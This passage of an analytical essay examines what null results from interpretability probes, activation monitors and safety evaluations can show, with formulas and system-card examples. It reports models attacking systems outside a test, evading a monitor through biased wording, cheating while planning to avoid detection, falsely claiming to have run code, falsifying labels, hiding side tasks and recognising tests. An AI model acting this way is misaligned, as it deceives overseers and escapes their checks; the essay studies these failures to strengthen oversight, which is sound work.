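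In practice, the researcher can compute an upper confidence limit. If the probe is right about a share *a* of *n* new CVs, the limit at 95% confidence is roughly

*a + 1.645 √(a(1 − a)/n)*

and the model passes if this is below 55%. Three possible results show how the two tests differ:

| New CVs | Probe's accuracy | Significantly better than guessing? | Upper limit | Passes? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
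| 100 | 51% | no | 59.2% | no |
| 2,000 | 51% | no | 52.8% | yes |
| 20,000 | 52.5% | yes | 53.1% | yes |

With 100 CVs, the probe shows no significant effect, but the sample is too small to rule out an accuracy of 59%. With 20,000, the activations almost certainly do carry some information about gender, and the model still passes because the amount is within the tolerance. (A full equivalence test also sets a lower limit, such as 45%, because anyone can reverse the answers of a probe that is reliably wrong.)

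The company can test 64 probes without a stricter limit because the certificate requires all of them to pass. If even one probe has a true accuracy of 55% or more, that probe has at most a 5% chance of passing, so the certificate has at most a 5% chance of being issued.

No sample is large enough to bring the tolerance down to zero. The regulator would need about 68 million CVs to have even a 50% chance of distinguishing a probe with a true accuracy of 50.01% from guessing, and more for a smaller effect. The regulator must therefore judge how much leakage matters, and should set the tolerance before seeing the results.

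Average accuracy can also hide rare cases in which the model's activations fully reveal gender. Suppose a probe is always right about the 1% of CVs that mention a single-sex school, and guesses on the rest. Its accuracy is 50.5%, well within the tolerance, but among 10 million applicants it would reliably identify the gender of 100,000. A rigorous certificate would set a separate accuracy limit for the CVs on which the probe is most confident.

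Another gap is that the company tested particular probes, and training may not have found the best ones. For linear readers, theory can cover a whole class at once. Let *δ* be the distance between the average activation for women's CVs and the average for men's, and consider every logistic reader whose list of weights has length at most *B*. By the convexity argument behind linear erasure, no such reader can get more than

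*1 − log₂(1 + e^(−Bδ/2))*

bits of usable information about gender, if the two groups are equally common. When *Bδ* is 0.1, this is about 0.036 bits. The bound is zero only if *δ* is zero, and an upper confidence limit for *δ* is always above zero. The limit on the weights matters because a reader with enormous weights could exploit a tiny difference. For probes with hidden layers, researchers usually have to train many and report the best. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, information can also be present in a form that no efficient reader could feasibly recover.

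### New inputs void the result

The confidence level applies only to inputs drawn from the same population as the test sample. If the company starts accepting CVs in Portuguese, a female engineer will call herself "engenheira" and a male one "engenheiro", and the model may easily identify gender from these words. The certificate gives no bound for these CVs because nobody sampled them.

A small change to the instructions can matter just as much. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a test in which the UK AI Security Institute gave the model difficult hacking exercises in a simulation where internet access seemed to be on by accident. When the instructions did not mention the internet, the model attacked targets outside the exercise in 60 of 499 runs. When they ruled out internet access more explicitly, it did so in 2 of 500. A tester who used only the more explicit instructions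 would have had about a 67% chance of seeing no such attacks in 100 runs. The institute counted actions rather than reading activations, but a null result from probes depends on the choice of inputs in the same way.

Developers also keep changing the models. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 appeared on September 1, and Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) followed on November 9. A certificate for Mythos 5.1 would have needed renewing within ten weeks.

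### What a silent monitor leaves open

Some monitors read a model's activations as it works and raise an alarm when a particular concept becomes active. Commercial safeguards already include such monitors. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* describes adding activation classifiers to GPT-5.6's safeguards to detect cyber abuse.

If a monitor for deception stays silent while a model answers a customer, there are several possible reasons:

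- The model has no concept of deception.
- The model has the concept, but it is inactive because the answer is honest.
- The concept is active, but in a form or a layer that the monitor misses.
- The model recognises deception in other people's conduct but misclassifies its own.

How much a silent monitor should reassure us depends on how often it misses a concept that is active and how likely the concept was to be active before we checked the monitor.

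Suppose the concept is active in 10% of conversations, and the monitor catches 60% of those cases and never raises a false alarm. In 1,000 conversations, the concept is active in 100, and the monitor catches 60. It stays silent in the other 940, and the concept is active in 40 of them. Silence therefore lowers the probability from 10% to 0.04/0.94, or about 4%. In general, if the starting probability is *p* and the monitor catches a share *s* of active cases,

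*P(active | silence) = p(1 − s) / (p(1 − s) + 1 − p)*

If the starting probability is 50%, silence from the same monitor lowers it only to 0.2/0.7, or about 29%. Silence that is enough to clear a model nobody had reason to suspect may therefore be far from enough to clear one that has already misbehaved.

This calculation is about the concept of deception, but an overseer cares whether the model actually deceives. Suppose 10% of conversations are deceptive, and in half of those the model doesn't classify its own conduct as deception. The monitor then catches only 30% of the deceptive conversations, and silence lowers the probability of deception from 10% to about 7%.

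### Deception probes

To use the formula, an overseer needs a value for *s*, and researchers do not have a trustworthy one for deception. A probe's test score is only as reliable as the labels on the test examples. This applies even to high scores, such as the AUCs between 0.96 and 0.999 for strategic deception probes on a 70-billion-parameter model, from a study cited in *Why Safety Probes Catch Liars But Miss Fanatics* (Haralambiev, 2026).

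Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) argue in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* that researchers lack examples they can confidently label. The paper focuses on strategic deception, in which a system systematically tries to cause a false belief to achieve something. A poker player who bluffs is deceiving strategically, whereas a dog that whines at the door when it only wants to play may have learned that whining gets it outside. One can distinguish the two by checking how the behaviour changes with what the other party believes. If the dog keeps whining at an owner who is plainly sceptical, it is probably acting out of habit.

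Language models raise the same problem. In one experiment that Smith and colleagues discuss, a model learned to summarise loan applications for a second model that made the decisions. Training rewarded it for favouring certain nationalities, while a monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The model learned to describe the disfavoured applicants in more critical language, which got past the monitor. The summaries alone are not enough to tell whether it planned this or picked up a reflex without anything like an intention to mislead.

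Many tests get models to lie by giving them a role. In one example from MASK, a widely used honesty test, the model plays a secret service agent who has to reassure the president after a security breach. Gemini 2.5 Pro answered that everything was secure, but it also included stage directions describing its ramrod-straight posture. When Smith and colleagues asked it who would be most likely to write prompts like those in the test, it very often named an AI safety researcher. If the model treats the exchange as fiction, it may not be trying to deceive anyone, and a silent probe might be right.

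Prompts can also change what a model believes. Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, a model from another developer, and then found it very hard to get the model to say otherwise. Telling it to "pretend" to be Qwen did not have the same effect. If a researcher labelled "I am Qwen" as a lie because the model calls itself Gemini elsewhere, they might be mislabelling an honest error.

A model's written reasoning sometimes makes its deception clear, as when it includes a plan to mislead. But if researchers label only these cases as deceptive, they can't tell whether a probe detects deception or just words about deception. They would also label as honest any deception that the model never puts into words, which is the kind an overseer most needs a probe to find.

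These problems leave *s* almost unconstrained. If *s* could be anything from 10% to 90%, silence would lower a starting probability of 10% to between 9% and 1%. As Haralambiev argues, a deception probe may also have nothing to detect if the model does not represent its conduct as deceptive, and better labels would not remove that limit.

### Can interpretability rule deception out?

Superposition and the errors of current tools prevent very confident conclusions from interpretability, even when a model is not trying to hide anything. Some researchers nonetheless hope that interpretability will provide highly reliable safeguards. They argue that a deceptive model can say whatever people want to hear, but that faking its internal processing would be much harder. Neel Nanda, who leads Google DeepMind's interpretability team, used to agree, but in *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive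 AI* (2025) he objects that this argument holds behavioural tests to a stricter standard than interpretability.

Proving that a model lacks something is especially hard, because a researcher who finds no mechanism for deception may have missed it. Nanda asks whether understanding 90%, 99% or 99.99% of a model would be enough to rule one out. One reader replied that people who understood 99.9% of a model could run only that part. Others answered that existing explanations cover more like 20% to 50% of the tiny parts of models they address, and that a reconstruction can include things nobody has understood.

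Nanda suggests that "highly reliable" roughly means a 99.9% chance of stopping a catastrophe. To show with 95% confidence that a detector catches at least 99.9% of deceptive cases, researchers would need to test it on about 3,000 correctly labelled deceptive cases without a single miss. Smith and colleagues doubt that the field has any good examples of deception. If they are right, researchers cannot currently show that a detector meets this standard, even if it does.

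Interpretability may be worth using even if it cannot give certainty. Smith and colleagues think that any detector that carries some signal could reduce risk, for example by flagging suspicious reasoning during safety tests. Nanda expects interpretability's errors to be less correlated with those of behavioural tests, which makes the combination stronger. The summary of a 2025 interview with Nanda by the podcast host Robert Wiblin suggests that picking up 90% of the concepts a model is using, 90% of the time, would help if other methods filled the gaps. If that means catching 81% of cases, a silent monitor would lower a 10% probability of deception to about 2%, which is useful but far from ruling it out.

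An alarm is stronger evidence than silence, because people can often check an alarm, whereas silence gives them nothing similar to check. Anthropic's natural language autoencoder turns a model's activations into a description in ordinary English. *Natural Language Autoencoders* reports that Claude Mythos Preview cheated on a training task, and that the descriptions showed it thinking about how to avoid detection. In another case, an early version of Mythos 5.1 rewrote the computer opponent in a browser game and claimed that one version had won decisively "in my runs". According to the tool's description, the model had never run anything. This was true, because the session had no tools for running code.

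Nanda's team has since moved further towards practical uses. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda (2025) argues for judging methods by whether they help with concrete safety tasks on today's models. One of his examples is Anthropic's work on a model's awareness of being tested, where simple steering worked better than more complex methods. This approach can show that a tool is useful without settling whether the tool could ever prove a model honest.

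### How laboratories word null results

When AI companies release a model, they usually publish a system card that describes its safety tests. Most null results in recent cards report that a search found no problem. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 uses phrases such as "We see no indication" and "We have not found evidence". These phrases accurately describe the search, but the reader still has to work out how likely it was to find a problem if there was one.

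The Mythos 5.1 card gives enough detail to do part of this calculation. Anthropic looked for sandbagging, which means deliberately doing badly on a test to seem less capable, in 500 transcripts sampled from biology and chemistry tests and 300 from cybersecurity tests. A grader model scored none of them above 1 out of 10. If the grader catches every case, the true rates are below about 0.6% and 1%, respectively, with 95% confidence. If it catches only 60% of cases, those limits rise to about 1% and 1.7%.

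Anthropic also examined the model's internals, but mostly in an early version and on transcripts that its behavioural monitoring had already flagged as concerning. This can reveal what the model was representing when it misbehaved, but it provides little evidence about unflagged transcripts, where a successful deception would be found.

OpenAI is often careful about interpreting zeros in its card for GPT-6 Astra. In one test, the model worked on very difficult hacking problems next to a planted system that it was not supposed to attack. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, attacked the planted system in 55.4% of runs, while Astra never did. OpenAI warns that this result does not establish that Astra would respect every boundary elsewhere. OpenAI expanded its discussion of this limitation six days after publishing the card.

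The same card is less carefully worded on hidden reasoning, in which a model conceals its working inside ordinary text about something else. The summary says OpenAI has "not seen evidence" of it, but a later section says evaluations indicate Astra "is not able" to do it. The later claim is stronger, and would need evidence that the tests could have brought out the ability if Astra had it.

Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, told OpenAI that low rates of misbehaviour in Apollo's tests of Astra were not substantial evidence about the model's alignment in either direction, partly because Apollo's testing period was short. In a simulated research task, Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs. A test of 500 runs would have had a 43% chance of finding no cases. In 41% to 51% of Apollo's samples, depending on how much reasoning Astra did, it also mentioned that it might be in a test.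 A model that recognises tests may behave differently outside them, and running more tests of the same kind would not solve this problem.

A model that behaves the same way in tests and in use could still do something too rarely for testers to see. Anthropic now tests whether its models can deliberately act this rarely.

Besides reporting searches, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) calls severe, pervasive misalignment that nobody has noticed "very unlikely". It supports this with four weaker claims, based on experience with earlier models, experience with training processes designed to produce misalignment, the way these models were trained, and the alignment assessment itself. This is closer to what a reader needs, because the argument includes both the starting probability and the effect of the tests. But the four claims justify "very unlikely" only if they are unlikely to be wrong together.

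In 2026, several Claude models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. Anthropic later acknowledged that its pre-release audits had not revealed misalignment this severe. By September, the Mythos 5.1 card rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as "low" instead of "very low", because of the added uncertainty. The earlier null results may have been accurate for what was tested, but the audits had not covered the situation in which the models misbehaved.

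### Checks an overseer can run

#### Plant some positives

An overseer can test how informative a monitor's silence is by planting cases and counting how many the monitor catches. The bounds that Veikherman and colleagues computed for imperfect probes depend on a similar check with edited photographs.

Anthropic does this with monitors that read a model's transcript, by giving the model an ordinary task on a Linux computer and a harmful side task to hide. In the hardest setting for the monitor, Mythos 5.1 completed the side task in about half of its attempts, and did so undetected in about 22% of all attempts. The monitor therefore missed roughly two in five of the completed side tasks, which gives an empirical estimate of *s* of about 60% for these tasks and this monitor.

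OpenAI used a monitor to sort misbehaviour by severity in 54,218 simulated coding tasks. The monitor found no cases in the most serious category, in which an action forms part of a broader misaligned plan. It had flagged planted cases of this kind in synthetic tests, so it could detect at least some of them. Without those tests, the result could have come from a monitor that never flags such cases.

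Planted cases are limited to what people can think of. A monitor may catch every lie that researchers know how to stage and miss one that arose in training. Varying the planted cases and having a separate team design them both help, but the measured value of *s* will probably still be too high for real cases.

#### Test a model that lacks the concept

Running the same tool on a model known to lack the concept shows what result to expect when the concept is absent. If the tool detects the concept there too, it is responding to something else. Rathi and Radford's probe for medical text worked almost as well on models that had learned hardly any medicine. The tool's score on the model without the concept is also a better baseline than chance. An overseer could use an equivalence test to certify that a probe scores no more than two points higher on the target model than on that one.

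Such models exist for subjects that developers can filter out of training text. Deception would be much harder to filter out, because lies appear throughout novels, news and ordinary conversation, and a filter strict enough to remove them all would also remove much of what a model needs to learn. A network with random weights is an easy substitute to make, but it lacks every other learned concept too, so testing a probe on it can't show whether the probe responds to deception or to another concept learned in training.

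#### Combine evidence with different errors

Suppose a concept has a 10% probability of being active, and two monitors each catch 60% of the cases where it is. If their misses are independent, both stay silent in only 16% of those cases, and silence from both lowers the probability to about 1.7%. If they miss the same cases, the second monitor adds nothing and the probability falls only to about 4%. Running one monitor ten times has the same problem, because it may miss a concept for the same reason every time.

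*Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card* raises the concern that many of the evaluators Anthropic uses come from the same family as the model they judge, so their agreement may reflect shared assumptions. The internal review of Mythos 5.1 has this weakness too, since a Claude model investigated the transcripts and grouped the findings, although people then reviewed them. A probe trained on human labels, an evaluator from another developer and a search of the training data would be less likely to fail together.

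Adding different tests helps only against failures that at least one of them could catch. In *Claude Mythos*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz thinks that a severe problem would be very difficult to hide from so many distinct tests, but that relatively simple strategies could still get a misaligned model through all of them. He says Anthropic's own trial with a deliberately misaligned model confirmed this.

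### When absence is bad news

A certificate that a model lacks dangerous knowledge should record whether the model can search the web or read files from users, since either could supply the missing facts.

An overseer should worry if a model has no concept of harm. Suppose a coding agent deletes the files in a folder without representing that anyone needs them. It has no internal signal of harm that could make it stop, and a monitor that looks for "harm" in its activations will stay silent. The monitor's record would look the same if the agent had never harmed anyone.

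When a monitor for a concept like harm or deception stays silent, that is weak evidence of safety unless the overseer also has evidence that the model has the concept, applies it to its own actions as well as other people's, and represents it in a form the monitor can read. One test is to let the agent delete needed files in a simulation, then show it a transcript of a person doing the same thing, and compare the monitor's readings. If the monitor flags only the person, its silence about the agent is not evidence that the agent is harmless.
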